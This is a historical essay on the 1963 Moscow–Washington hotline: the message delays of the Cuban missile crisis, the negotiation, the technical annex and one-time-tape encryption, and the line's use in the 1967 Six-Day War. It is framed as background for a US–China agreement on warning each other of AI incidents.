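# The Moscow–Washington hotline and later crisis agreements, and what they imply for a US–China agreement on AI

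## The Cuban missile crisis and the case for a direct line

The Moscow–Washington hotline is a text link between the leaders of the United States and Russia. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments agreed to build it. It began as two telegraph circuits with teleprinters at each end, though it is famous as a red telephone. Three related agreements followed: one in 1971 on nuclear accidents, one in 1972 on incidents between the two navies at sea, and one in 1987 that set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanently staffed office in each capital. The Cold War record is useful now because in September 2026 the United States and China announced a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

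### What a risk-reduction agreement is

Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, counts the hotline as the first bilateral arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow. It is more exactly a risk-reduction agreement, which uses communication, notification or rules of conduct to lower the chance of war by accident or misreading, and leaves both arsenals as they were. An arms limitation agreement caps or bans weapons, which was the aim of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that the two governments opened in 1969. The Reagan White House, in *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985), gave the hotline's purpose as precluding "delays, misunderstandings, and misinterpretations" that might lead to hostilities.

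The case for a direct line assumed that a nuclear war was more likely to start through accident, misperception or miscalculation than through a deliberate attack. As Miller explains the reasoning, a deliberate attack would be so devastating for both countries that neither was likely to choose one. If that is right, both governments want to avoid war in a crisis, and better information helps them do so even if they disagree about everything else. The argument is much weaker if one of them intends to attack or wants the other to be frightened.

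A notification is a message that one government has promised to send another when a defined event happens or is planned. The standard example is advance notice of a large military exercise, because without it, troops gathering near a border look like preparation for an attack. A government is obliged to send a notification, whereas its leader can choose whether to use the hotline and what to say on it.

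An executive agreement is an international agreement that the US president can bring into force without the Senate's consent. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and that process can take months or fail. The hotline memorandum took effect the day negotiators signed it, according to the State Department's narrative *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

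### Letters between Moscow and Washington in October 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The two men then bargained for about a week with no way to talk directly.

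Kennedy could telephone his allies during the crisis, but he had no similar link to Moscow. On 26 October he discussed the crisis with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on a line so bad that the transcript is full of gaps. The next day he left a meeting to speak to the American general commanding NATO's forces on a secure telephone to Paris. Both calls are in *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a State Department volume of documents from the time.

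A private letter from Khrushchev went through the US embassy in Moscow. A messenger brought the Russian text, and embassy staff translated it and cabled the translation in sections to the State Department, which relayed it to the White House. The original followed by air. Later writers use the letter of 26 October to show how slow this was. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) closed with an appeal to relieve the situation. Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington that week, and the times below, taken from official logs, account for the difference.

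| Step | Moscow time | Washington time | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger hands the letter to the US embassy | 4:43 p.m., 26 Oct | 9:43 a.m., 26 Oct | 0 |
| Time on the embassy's telegram | 7:00 p.m. | noon | 2 h 17 min |
| First section reaches the State Department | 1:00 a.m., 27 Oct | 6:00 p.m. | 8 h 17 min |
| Last section reaches the State Department | 4:00 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. | 11 h 17 min |
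| Department passes the letter to the White House | 4:15 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |

The often-quoted figure of "nearly twelve hours" holds up. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) gives "more than 12 hours", which is slightly too high, and Time magazine reported when Moscow accepted the link that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. If the time on the telegram is when the embassy finished its English text, translation took a little over two hours and the cable system took the other nine, though popular accounts tend to blame both. The difference matters because a direct line removes the relays but still leaves the messages to be translated.

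Broadcasting a message was faster. On 27 October Radio Moscow read out a second message from Khrushchev at 5 p.m. local time (10 a.m. in Washington), just as a messenger was delivering the Russian text to the US embassy. Kennedy had the first part of it during a meeting that began at 10. He replied by telegram that evening, and officials also gave a copy to the Soviet embassy and released the text to the press. The next day Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, answered through the English service of TASS, the Soviet news agency. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, responded to the broadcast at once, "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

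The two leaders thus had one channel that was private but slow and another that was quick but public. They also used go-betweens. A counsellor at the Soviet embassy tried out terms on John Scali, a television correspondent, over lunch. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, carried proposals both ways. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin noted in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Kennedy had given him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. This was the nearest thing to a hotline in October 1962, but it only connected two buildings in Washington, and Dobrynin still had to report to Moscow by cable.

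### What the delay cost

Kennedy's advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), met at 10 a.m. on 26 October, seventeen minutes after a messenger had delivered Khrushchev's letter to the American embassy in Moscow. Kennedy told them that the missiles would leave Cuba only through an invasion or a trade. Nobody in the room knew that Khrushchev had just outlined a trade, in which the need for Soviet military specialists on the island "would disappear" if the United States promised not to invade. The Americans spent the whole working day discussing how to get such an offer while the letter was already at their embassy. That evening Kennedy told Macmillan about hints of a bargain of this kind but described the prospect as too vague to act on, apparently without having seen the letter.

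Khrushchev's second message added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He sent it a little over twenty-four hours after the first, but the two reached Washington only about thirteen hours apart, most of them at night, and Kennedy had not yet answered the first when the second came in. The summary records of that Saturday in the State Department volume show his advisers guessing at the reason for the new demand. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that hard-liners had published their preferred demands to block Khrushchev's private offer. The treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, thought it might be a stalling tactic. Kennedy remarked that the proposals were coming so fast that they made a kind of shield for continued work on the missile sites. That same day, intelligence analysts thought it most likely that the Soviet leaders had come to expect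 early American action against the bases and wanted to prevent it.

Making the Soviet demand public also did damage. Kennedy considered the missiles in Turkey obsolete and had been willing to think about removing them, but he complained that he had now lost the chance to talk to the Turks privately.

A direct line would have delivered the two messages sooner, but they would still have made different demands. It might have allowed Kennedy to answer the first on the afternoon of the 26th. If the analysts were right about Soviet fears, an early answer might have made the second message unnecessary, though this is conjecture that can't be tested.

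The deadlines make a stronger case for a direct line. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the American government would have to make certain decisions within twelve or possibly twenty-four hours. By then air defences in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending an air strike on Monday and an invasion a week later. If a private letter took eleven and a half hours to arrive, a reply could not come back within twelve hours and could barely come back within twenty-four. The president had made a similar calculation that afternoon, warning that another round of letters about Turkey would lose a day while the Soviets finished more missiles. He accepted the terms implied in the first letter and, as the National Security Archive recounts, privately assured Khrushchev that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed.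 Khrushchev agreed the next day.

### Proposals before the crisis

The idea of the hotline predated the crisis. On 26 October, before the letter had reached Washington in full, a planning group under the ExComm listed subjects that the United States might negotiate once talks began. Its "safeguards against miscalculations" included an existing proposal for direct communication facilities between the two countries' national command centres.

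The idea of a direct line began with concern about surprise attack. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* credits the Soviet Union with the first specific proposals for safeguards, in 1954. Western governments pressed for a conference of experts on the subject, which met in Geneva in 1958 and ended without result. Miller attributes the failures of those years to Washington and Moscow seeing different dangers and wanting different things from the talks. By his account, a direct link between the leaders had also been proposed by 1958, without success.

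Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist who did much to found the theory of nuclear bargaining, made a more general argument. In a 1957 essay on limited war, which Miller quotes, he argued that two enemies can keep a war limited only if both understand where the limits lie. Because talking is hardest during a war, they should keep channels open beforehand. In his best-known statement on unintended war, written in 1966, after the hotline was set up, he argued that a general war would very probably begin reluctantly or by mistake. Stopping it would be harder than anything a modern country had ever attempted, and would depend centrally on some kind of communication. He added that leaders cannot count on having a fast link in an emergency unless someone has set it up in advance. *High-Stakes Hotline*, a history published by the regional newspaper 27east, lists him among those who promoted a hotline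 before the crisis. It also reports that he credited the novel *Red Alert*, the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*, with making the superpowers more aware of the need for one.

Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, a Sunday supplement carried by American newspapers, led the public campaign for a direct line. This Day in Quotes records that on 20 March 1960 he published an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev under the heading "RE: ACCIDENTAL WAR", urging "the establishment of a direct telephone line between you". According to 27east, he then pestered both of that year's presidential candidates, Kennedy and Richard Nixon.

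Kennedy was not yet persuaded in July 1962 that he needed a direct line to Khrushchev. When a reporter asked him on 23 July whether he planned a telephone line for emergencies, he said he had not done that, according to *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*. He said the two governments could already communicate, and "the problem is not, at the present time, communications" but a difference of viewpoint. This is still the best short objection to hotlines, and the missile crisis that October did not refute it, since the quarrel over Cuba was real. But Kennedy did not mention that two governments with a real quarrel may also have very little time.

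### Why the clauses of 1962 went nowhere

When Kennedy gave that answer, his own government had been proposing such a link for three months. The disarmament programme he presented to the UN General Assembly in September 1961 had included advance notice of military movements, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and a commission to study other risks, such as "failure of communication". The American treaty outline of 18 April 1962, submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, went further and called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general. The Soviet draft treaty of 15 March contained nothing on war by accident or miscalculation, but on 16 July, a week before Kennedy's news conference, the Soviet delegation amended it to add improved communications between the same people.

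By the summer of 1962, both governments had included roughly the same clause in their plans for general and complete disarmament, under which all states would disband their armed forces in stages. Nothing came of the clause because it would take effect only with a disarmament treaty, and the negotiators in Geneva were nowhere near agreeing on one. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the Soviet measures as "not separable from the rest of the Soviet program".

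The proposals that accompanied the clause made it harder to agree on. The same Soviet amendments would have banned joint manoeuvres by the forces of two or more states, which NATO could hardly accept because its members trained together. Disarmament also required inspection, and in a cable about Cuba on 26 October, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rated the chance that the Soviets would permit real inspection of their missile sites as remote. A telegraph line needs no inspectors, since either side can check that it works by sending a message, but because it was tied to disarmament it had to wait for an answer to the inspection problem. Negotiators probably also had a bargaining motive for keeping the line in the package, since giving away the item that everybody wanted would have left them less to trade for the items in dispute.

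On 12 December 1962, seven weeks after the crisis, the American delegation in Geneva proposed the communications link again, in a paper whose measures the two governments could adopt together or one at a time. This time Moscow agreed. Both the fear of war and the form of the offer had changed since July, so the timing alone does not show which change mattered more.

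## How the hotline was agreed and built, December 1962 to August 1963

The American paper of 12 December 1962 was titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". In the passages Miller quotes, the Americans pointed out that one government can easily mistake another's accident, or an act nobody authorised, for a deliberate move. In a crisis, such a mistake could lead to "a rapid and disproportionate response". A fast link would give the other government a chance to explain before anyone acted on the error.

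The paper referred to links between major capitals, without limiting them to Washington and Moscow, and did not define an emergency. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Americans thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use a link. Their one example was a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two states directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation. Leaving the term undefined probably saved months, since the two delegations could have quarreled over a definition.

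### Moscow's answer

The Soviet government took almost four months to reply. That winter the two governments were mainly negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the talks were going badly. Moscow would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted at least seven. On 5 April 1963 Semyon Tsarapkin, head of the Soviet delegation in Geneva, told a full session of the disarmament committee that his government accepted the link. It no longer tied the link to general disarmament, as it had in its amendments of July 1962.

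Miller, relying on Mason Willrich's memoir, reports that Moscow's acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the missile crisis. Willrich worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and drafted the delegation's instructions for the talks on the link, so he could know what Washington expected, but he was much less able to judge why Moscow had changed its mind.

Relations were still cold. On the day of Tsarapkin's announcement, Kennedy met Rusk, Bundy, Robert Kennedy and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, to discuss a harsh message from Khrushchev that Dobrynin had delivered. In the transcript, the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation*, Robert Kennedy compares the message's author to "a fellow who just came off Mars". Thompson thought that Khrushchev's quarrel with China was pushing him towards a harder line, and the group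 worried that he might shoot down an American plane over Cuba. They also regretted not making their meaning clear to their own ambassador in Moscow, who therefore had not made it clear to the Russians.

Kennedy had told reporters the previous July that communications were not the problem, but now he complained that "Khrushchev is not getting any contact with us". He proposed sending his brother or Rusk to Moscow. Nobody in the transcript mentions the hotline, though censors have cut parts of the tape and other parts are garbled.

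Tsarapkin may also have wanted something to show for a year of talks. An Associated Press report of 9 April, preserved in Papers Past's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, says the committee's draft report to the United Nations, written the week before, recorded no progress on a test ban, general disarmament or related lesser measures. Tsarapkin called the agreement in principle on a hotline the conference's only positive achievement. If the Soviet government wanted to look constructive without admitting inspectors, it had few other offers to accept. This is an inference from the timing, and the missile crisis may still have been the deeper reason.

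The State Department's published documents for these years, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contain little evidence of who decided what. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, on arms control, covers the test-ban talks in detail but never mentions the hotline. The office's *List of Documents* for a supplement to the volume includes a conversation on 30 November 1962, twelve days before the American paper, in which Rusk discussed measures against surprise attack with Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader. None of the document titles for 1963 mentions the hotline. Titles are weak evidence, but they suggest that officials below the president handled most of the work.

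### The talks in Geneva

Charles Stelle, the acting head of the American delegation, and Tsarapkin held their first private meeting on the hotline on 9 April at the American headquarters in Geneva. The Associated Press expected no dramatic result and predicted that the two men would call in telecommunications experts to work out the circuit. It also raised the political question of whether to include anyone else.

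A spokesman for the British delegation told reporters that Britain would like to join the discussions "at an appropriate time", but declined to say when. American officials were unenthusiastic. They expected that if they admitted Britain, other countries with claims to great-power status, especially France, would ask for the same, and the "hot line" would become a "hot network" and lose much of its value. The report does not explain why, but a line with four or five users could hardly carry a private exchange between two leaders. France was boycotting the conference and could not press its case there. Britain made no formal move to attend the first meeting, and the final agreement had only two parties. It also left out the UN secretary-general, whom both governments had included in their 1962 proposals.

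Kennedy prepared the public for the agreement in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He said the two countries had a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war and that a direct link could help prevent each from misreading the other in a crisis. Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the agreement ten days later.

| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| American working paper | 12 December 1962 | – |
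| Soviet acceptance in principle | 5 April 1963 | 114 |
| First private meeting of Stelle and Tsarapkin | 9 April | 4 |
| Signature | 20 June | 72 |
| Link opens | 30 August | 71 |

The process took 261 days, and the longest stage was the wait for a Soviet answer. After Moscow agreed in principle, negotiators took eleven weeks to produce a text and engineers took ten to build the link.

### The memorandum and its annex

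The main text of the *Memorandum of Understanding*, in the Aerospace Corporation's copy, has three short paragraphs. In the first, the two governments agree to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" as soon as technically feasible. In the second, each takes responsibility for the arrangements on its own territory and promises to keep the link working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The third refers to the annex.

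The promise of prompt delivery mattered because a fast circuit would have been little use if the message then sat on a duty officer's desk. In October 1962, embassies and telegraph offices had delayed Khrushchev's letter by hours. The other obligations were light. Neither government promised to send a message in an emergency or to answer one. The text has no end date, withdrawal procedure or provision for inspection.

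The annex has seven clauses, nearly all of them about equipment. Clause 1 sets out the physical link:

- a terminal in each capital, with teleprinters, which are typewriters that send and receive text over a wire
- a telegraph cable circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, for the messages themselves
- a radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco, which the operators at the two ends would use to coordinate their work.

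Both circuits were "full-time duplex", meaning that they stayed open day and night and carried traffic in both directions at once. The two governments could add a second cable circuit if experience showed that they needed one. Under clause 2, the radio circuit was also the back-up if the cable failed, and each terminal had to be able to switch its equipment over quickly. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that the cable was accidentally cut several times, once by a farmer in Finland with a bulldozer.

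Under clause 3, Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each capital needed machines that could print the other's alphabet. The United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of English-language equipment and received four Russian sets in return. Each delivery included special tools, operating instructions and a year's supply of spare parts, and neither side paid for what it received.

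The cipher equipment in clause 4 came on different terms. The United States supplied four sets for the Moscow terminal and the Soviet Union paid for them. The clause also covers the key tapes, the rolls of punched paper on which the encryption depended. Each government would prepare the tapes for its own outgoing messages and deliver copies to the other's terminal through its embassy there. (The brackets in the published text match each embassy with the wrong capital. Crypto Museum describes the actual arrangement, in which the American embassy delivered American tapes to the terminal in Moscow.)

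Under clause 5, each government named an agency to run the link, and the two agencies could settle technical matters between themselves. They could therefore change an operating procedure that worked badly without sending diplomats back to Geneva. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon staffed the American terminal under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Crypto Museum, civilians ran the Soviet one. Clause 6 applied existing international standards for telegraph and radio circuits, so the negotiators did not have to write their own.

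Under clause 7, the Soviet Union rented the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States rented the line from Washington to London, including the Atlantic crossing, and they split the cost of the section between Helsinki and London equally. On the radio circuit, each government paid for the messages it sent. The two governments leased capacity on existing lines, so they did not have to lay any cable. The Atlantic crossing used TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable. The German broadcaster DW notes in *Ukraine war* that teleprinters were already old-fashioned in 1963. That was probably an advantage for people trying to build a dependable link in ten weeks.

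### Why the link carried text

When they chose teleprinters for the hotline, the two governments lacked a telephone link that was safe from eavesdropping. The State Department already used the overseas telephone service to reach its Moscow embassy, though only rarely, so Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) can't be quite right that teleprinters were chosen because a telephone link was not available. A State Department official explained in the news digest *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* that anybody could listen in on a call, whereas cables could go in code. Crypto Museum adds that encrypting speech reliably was very hard in the 1960s, and that sharing a machine that could do it would have given away secret technology.

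Language was the other reason, and Crypto Museum considers it the more important one. Kennedy spoke no Russian and Khrushchev no English, so a telephone call would have required interpreters to translate in real time during a crisis, with no chance to correct themselves. Rijmenants (2009), a writer on the history of cryptography, says that the planners rejected a voice link because spontaneous talk could lead to wrong translations or unwise remarks. The sender's advisers can read a written message before it goes out, and the recipient can study it before answering. Both accounts were written later, so they are better evidence of the reasoning than of who did the reasoning.

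The test-ban talks had just shown this danger. Late in 1962 Arthur Dean, then the chief American negotiator, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister about how many inspections Washington might accept. No interpreter was present. The Soviets understood that Washington would accept two to four a year, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December to agree. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In March 1963 the head of the disarmament agency was still trying to clear the matter up in Geneva, and the Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower number. If two experienced diplomats could misunderstand each other in person, two leaders speaking over a bad line could easily have a worse misunderstanding.

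Each side must write in its own language, so the sender knows exactly what the words mean and the recipient relies on translators who work for its own government. The drawback is delay, because a faster circuit did not shorten the two hours or so it took to translate a letter like Khrushchev's.

### One-time tape

The two governments wanted to keep outsiders from reading their messages, but neither could let the other examine its cipher machines. An ordinary cipher machine scrambles text by a method built into its wheels or circuits, so an enemy engineer who takes one apart learns something about every other message its owner sends on that type of machine. One-time tape avoids this problem because the machine itself contains no secret.

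A teleprinter represents each character by five positions on a paper tape, each with a hole (1) or without one (0). The key is a second tape, punched with random characters. The machine compares the two tapes position by position, and sends a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The letter A gives this result:

| | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
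| Random key character | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal on the line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the other end, an identical machine makes the same comparison between the signal and an identical key tape, which gives back 1 1 0 0 0, the letter A.

An eavesdropper who picks up 1 0 1 0 1 learns nothing. If the key character had been 0 0 1 0 1, the same signal would have meant E, and every other letter also has a key that fits. Since the keys are random, all of them are equally likely. The same is true of a whole message. Every text of the right length is a possible solution, and no amount of computing can pick out the true one. The method fails if the key is not really random, if someone else gets a copy of it, or if an operator uses the same stretch of tape twice. It also uses a lot of tape. Crypto Museum puts Khrushchev's letter of 26 October at about 3,000 words, which would need roughly 45 metres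 of key at the usual ten characters to the inch.

Both terminals used the ETCRRM, a teleprinter cipher machine made by the Norwegian company STK. Crypto Museum says that the two governments regarded the maker as neutral and impartial. That is an odd description of a company in a NATO country that, as the same page notes, was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. Moscow could accept the machine anyway because it only combined two tapes. A Soviet engineer could check that it did so correctly, and neither side had to reveal anything about its own codes.

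The secrecy therefore depended on the tapes. Crypto Museum reports that the Soviets insisted on making their own keys, which led to the arrangement in clause 4. Couriers then had to carry the rolls to the other capital without anyone copying them on the way. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) describes one precaution, a stamp across the side of each roll. Anyone who unrolled the paper to read it could not rewind it with exactly the same tension, so the stamp would no longer line up.

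### Installing and testing the link

American teleprinters went to Moscow by air that summer. The Soviet machines, built in East Germany, had bilingual keys and a switch for changing alphabets. An Associated Press photograph shows the keyboard of one that reached the Pentagon on 26 August. Real Time 1960s' *Moscow Washington Hot Line Up and Running*, a digest of news from the period, reports the link passed its tests the same day. Miller and Smithsonian Magazine both give the accepted opening date, 30 August 1963. Crypto Museum says the hotline was operational by 13 July, but it also reproduces the photograph's caption, and the Pentagon could hardly have run the full link before its Soviet machines arrived.

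The first American message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", a typist's exercise that uses every letter and numeral, so it reveals any faulty key. Accounts of the reply differ. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the New York Times reported the next day that Moscow had sent a similar test in Russian, which the American operators found completely unintelligible. According to Crypto Museum, the Soviets sent a poetic description of the sunset over Moscow. Both accounts could be true, since the operators could have tried again after a garbled first test.

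At first the White House had no terminal, so the Pentagon had to pass on any messages that arrived. Soviet sources said that the Moscow terminal was in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office, and that there were arrangements to send him copies of messages wherever he was. Crypto Museum cites indications that the terminal was in the Communist Party's headquarters instead. In either case, keeping the promise of prompt delivery depended on a short final stretch inside each capital that the other government could not see or test.

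### Objections at the time

Crypto Museum says that before the missile crisis, military advisers on both sides did not want their leaders to talk directly. It doesn't name the advisers or give their reasons, but an adviser might reasonably fear that a leader with a private line would make concessions before anyone had briefed him.

Some allies also feared that Washington would settle European questions with Moscow without their knowledge. At the meeting of 5 April, Kennedy suggested sending his brother to see Khrushchev, and Thompson warned that the West Germans and the French would suspect a deal over Berlin. Kennedy answered that he didn't think the harm would be that great. They were discussing an envoy, but the hotline, as a private line to the Kremlin, could raise the same suspicion.

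On 20 June 1963, the White House called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and said it hoped broader measures would follow (Kennedy, 1963, *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow by Direct Telecommunications Facilities*).

In their 1964 election platform, the Republicans accused the administration of seeking accommodations with Communism without adequate safeguards or compensating gains. They said it had alienated allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend", and they compared its policy to the path that began at Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938.

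The complaint about safeguards is weak, because the United States gave up no weapons. The complaint about allies is stronger, because Washington had kept the British out. But allies needed such a line less, since Kennedy could already telephone them.

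## How the hotline has been used since 1967

For its first four years, the hotline carried only tests and an annual New Year's greeting, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about a 1967 attack on an American ship. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts eleven known episodes in which either government used it during the Cold War. The first was the Six-Day War of June 1967. It was also the only one whose messages scholars could readily read when the paper was written, so most of the evidence about the hotline's effect comes from that war.

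### Who wrote first in 1967

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel, which the United States supported, fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria. On 12 May, Moscow passed Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then expelled UN troops from the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. Neither superpower used the hotline in the three weeks before the war. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged letters through their diplomats, but Kosygin didn't answer the last one, Johnson's plea of 28 May for parallel action. Simon and Simon fault Moscow for not using the hotline, though Johnson didn't use it either.

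Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June. Kosygin sent the first message from Moscow at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, and it reached the Pentagon twelve minutes later. Smithsonian Magazine credits Johnson with the first use, but the message it describes was sent three days later. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, discovered that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

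Llewellyn Thompson, again ambassador to Moscow, spent part of that week with Johnson in the Situation Room. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he recalled that the Russians would not start until the president was physically at his end of the line. He also said that the American operators asked their Soviet colleagues how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and sent Johnson's reply that way, which made the Russians wonder if he was mocking them. The archive copy of *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) is addressed "To Chairman Kosygin", so either the operators changed it or Thompson misremembered.

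Kosygin's message asked Johnson to use his influence on Israel to stop the fighting. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow drafted it before the war began, perhaps to buy time for Egypt. The message lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, but Simon and Simon admit that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread. Kosygin had also inspected the terminal beforehand and said that he might need it soon, but a leader who expected a war might have good reasons to prepare a message.

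The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts twenty messages by 10 June. In Simon and Simon's table, Johnson sent ten, Kosygin sent nine, and the last was a copy of a telegram from Dean Rusk, still secretary of state, to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. None exceeded 500 words. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a copy of the State Department's published documents, includes the operators' times for some of Kosygin's messages:

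| Message from Kosygin (Washington time) | Sent | Received | Johnson has it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June, demanding Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 | 10:31 | 43 min |
| 8 June, on the USS Liberty | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 | 12:30 | 10 min |
| 10 June, threatening military action | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 | 9:05 | 17 min |
| 10 June, on the Israeli advance | 9:44 a.m. | 9:52 | 10:05 | 21 min |
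| 10 June, on contact with Damascus | 11:31 a.m. | 11:34 | 11:43 | 12 min |

Khrushchev's letter of October 1962 took eleven and a half hours to reach Washington. Translation caused less delay in June 1967, because the texts were short and translators produced a quick version by sight before working on the official one. Without the quick version on the morning of 8 June, Johnson would have waited until 12:35 p.m. for the official translation.

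### The ceasefire and the American carriers

On 6 June Kosygin asked for a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the armistice lines. Johnson replied at about 10 a.m. that Moscow should support an American draft UN resolution that provided for both. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. In the meantime his ambassador in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire with no withdrawal. According to Thompson, the Americans were elated and surprised, since they would probably have agreed to the withdrawal as well.

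Thompson thought that the Russians had a communications problem. In Simon and Simon's slightly different account, Moscow told Fedorenko to accept the bare ceasefire if he could get nothing better. But they agree that there was a delay, and report that a deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Kosygin could not get word to his own ambassador in time, even though he could reach Johnson by hotline in minutes.

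In the same message of 6 June, Johnson objected that Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. He pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. American diplomats had already made this complaint with little effect. Simon and Simon report that this time Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the attack on Egypt. The ships replied that no American planes had, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

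No other message that week is more likely to have changed what a government did. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge and Johnson raised it twice more. It is also hard to tell how much the effect depended on the hotline and how much on the message coming from the president. A personal letter from him might have worked just as well through the embassy, though later.

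### The USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American naval ship off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet, the US Navy's force in the Mediterranean, ordered armed planes from two carriers to the scene. Soviet observers could easily have concluded that the United States was entering the war. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson sent Kosygin a message saying that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, that planes were on their way, and that "investigation is the sole purpose" of the flight. Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

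An American official had already telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington at 10:15 about the planes, but the chargé still had to report to Moscow. Simon and Simon say that Kosygin first learned of the attack over the hotline. Thompson called the message the right way to use the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians. Walt Rostow, Johnson's special assistant, told the president that day that the two governments had built the link partly to prevent such misreadings.

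Johnson's description of the flight was inaccurate. The fleet's orders, in the Jewish Virtual Library collection, show that at 9:39 a.m. its commander declared the attackers hostile and authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship. He recalled the strikes at 10:40, before Johnson's message went out. Johnson may not have known about these orders. Nothing went wrong, but if the recall had come later and a pilot had opened fire, his reassurance would have looked like a lie.

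### The threat of 10 June

By 10 June Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and Moscow had just broken off relations with Israel. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within a few hours, his government would take an independent decision that might lead to a clash between the superpowers and "a grave catastrophe". It was prepared to take "necessary actions", he added, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the CIA director, remembered the president's advisers speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

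Johnson answered without a threat of his own. He passed on Israel's assurances that it was ceasing fire and asked Kosygin to press the Syrians, whom Washington could not reach. Kosygin replied five minutes after Johnson's message went out, saying that Israel was still advancing towards Damascus. If the operators' times are right, Moscow considered Johnson's message only briefly, although the argument for using text had been that it would give leaders time to reflect.

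Meanwhile McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Johnson agreed. Helms expected Soviet submarines to notice and report the move at once. Johnson used the fleet to warn Moscow but did not mention it in his hotline messages to Kosygin, which were reassuring. Some historians credit the fleet with making Moscow back down. Simon and Simon say the orders went out too late for that. The written order supports them, since it is timed at 11:22 a.m., when the hotline exchange was nearly over, and called only for moderate speed.

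Scholars disagree about whether the hotline helped that morning. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, suggested in 1991 that the exchange may have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers, while Miller argues that the hotline made the crisis worse at one point. Kosygin's threat probably did less to stop the fighting than the timing suggests. Rusk had sent Israel an urgent demand for a ceasefire the night before. When Washington's next warning reached the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, he reported that the Israelis had already decided to stop, partly because they could see how anxious the Americans were.

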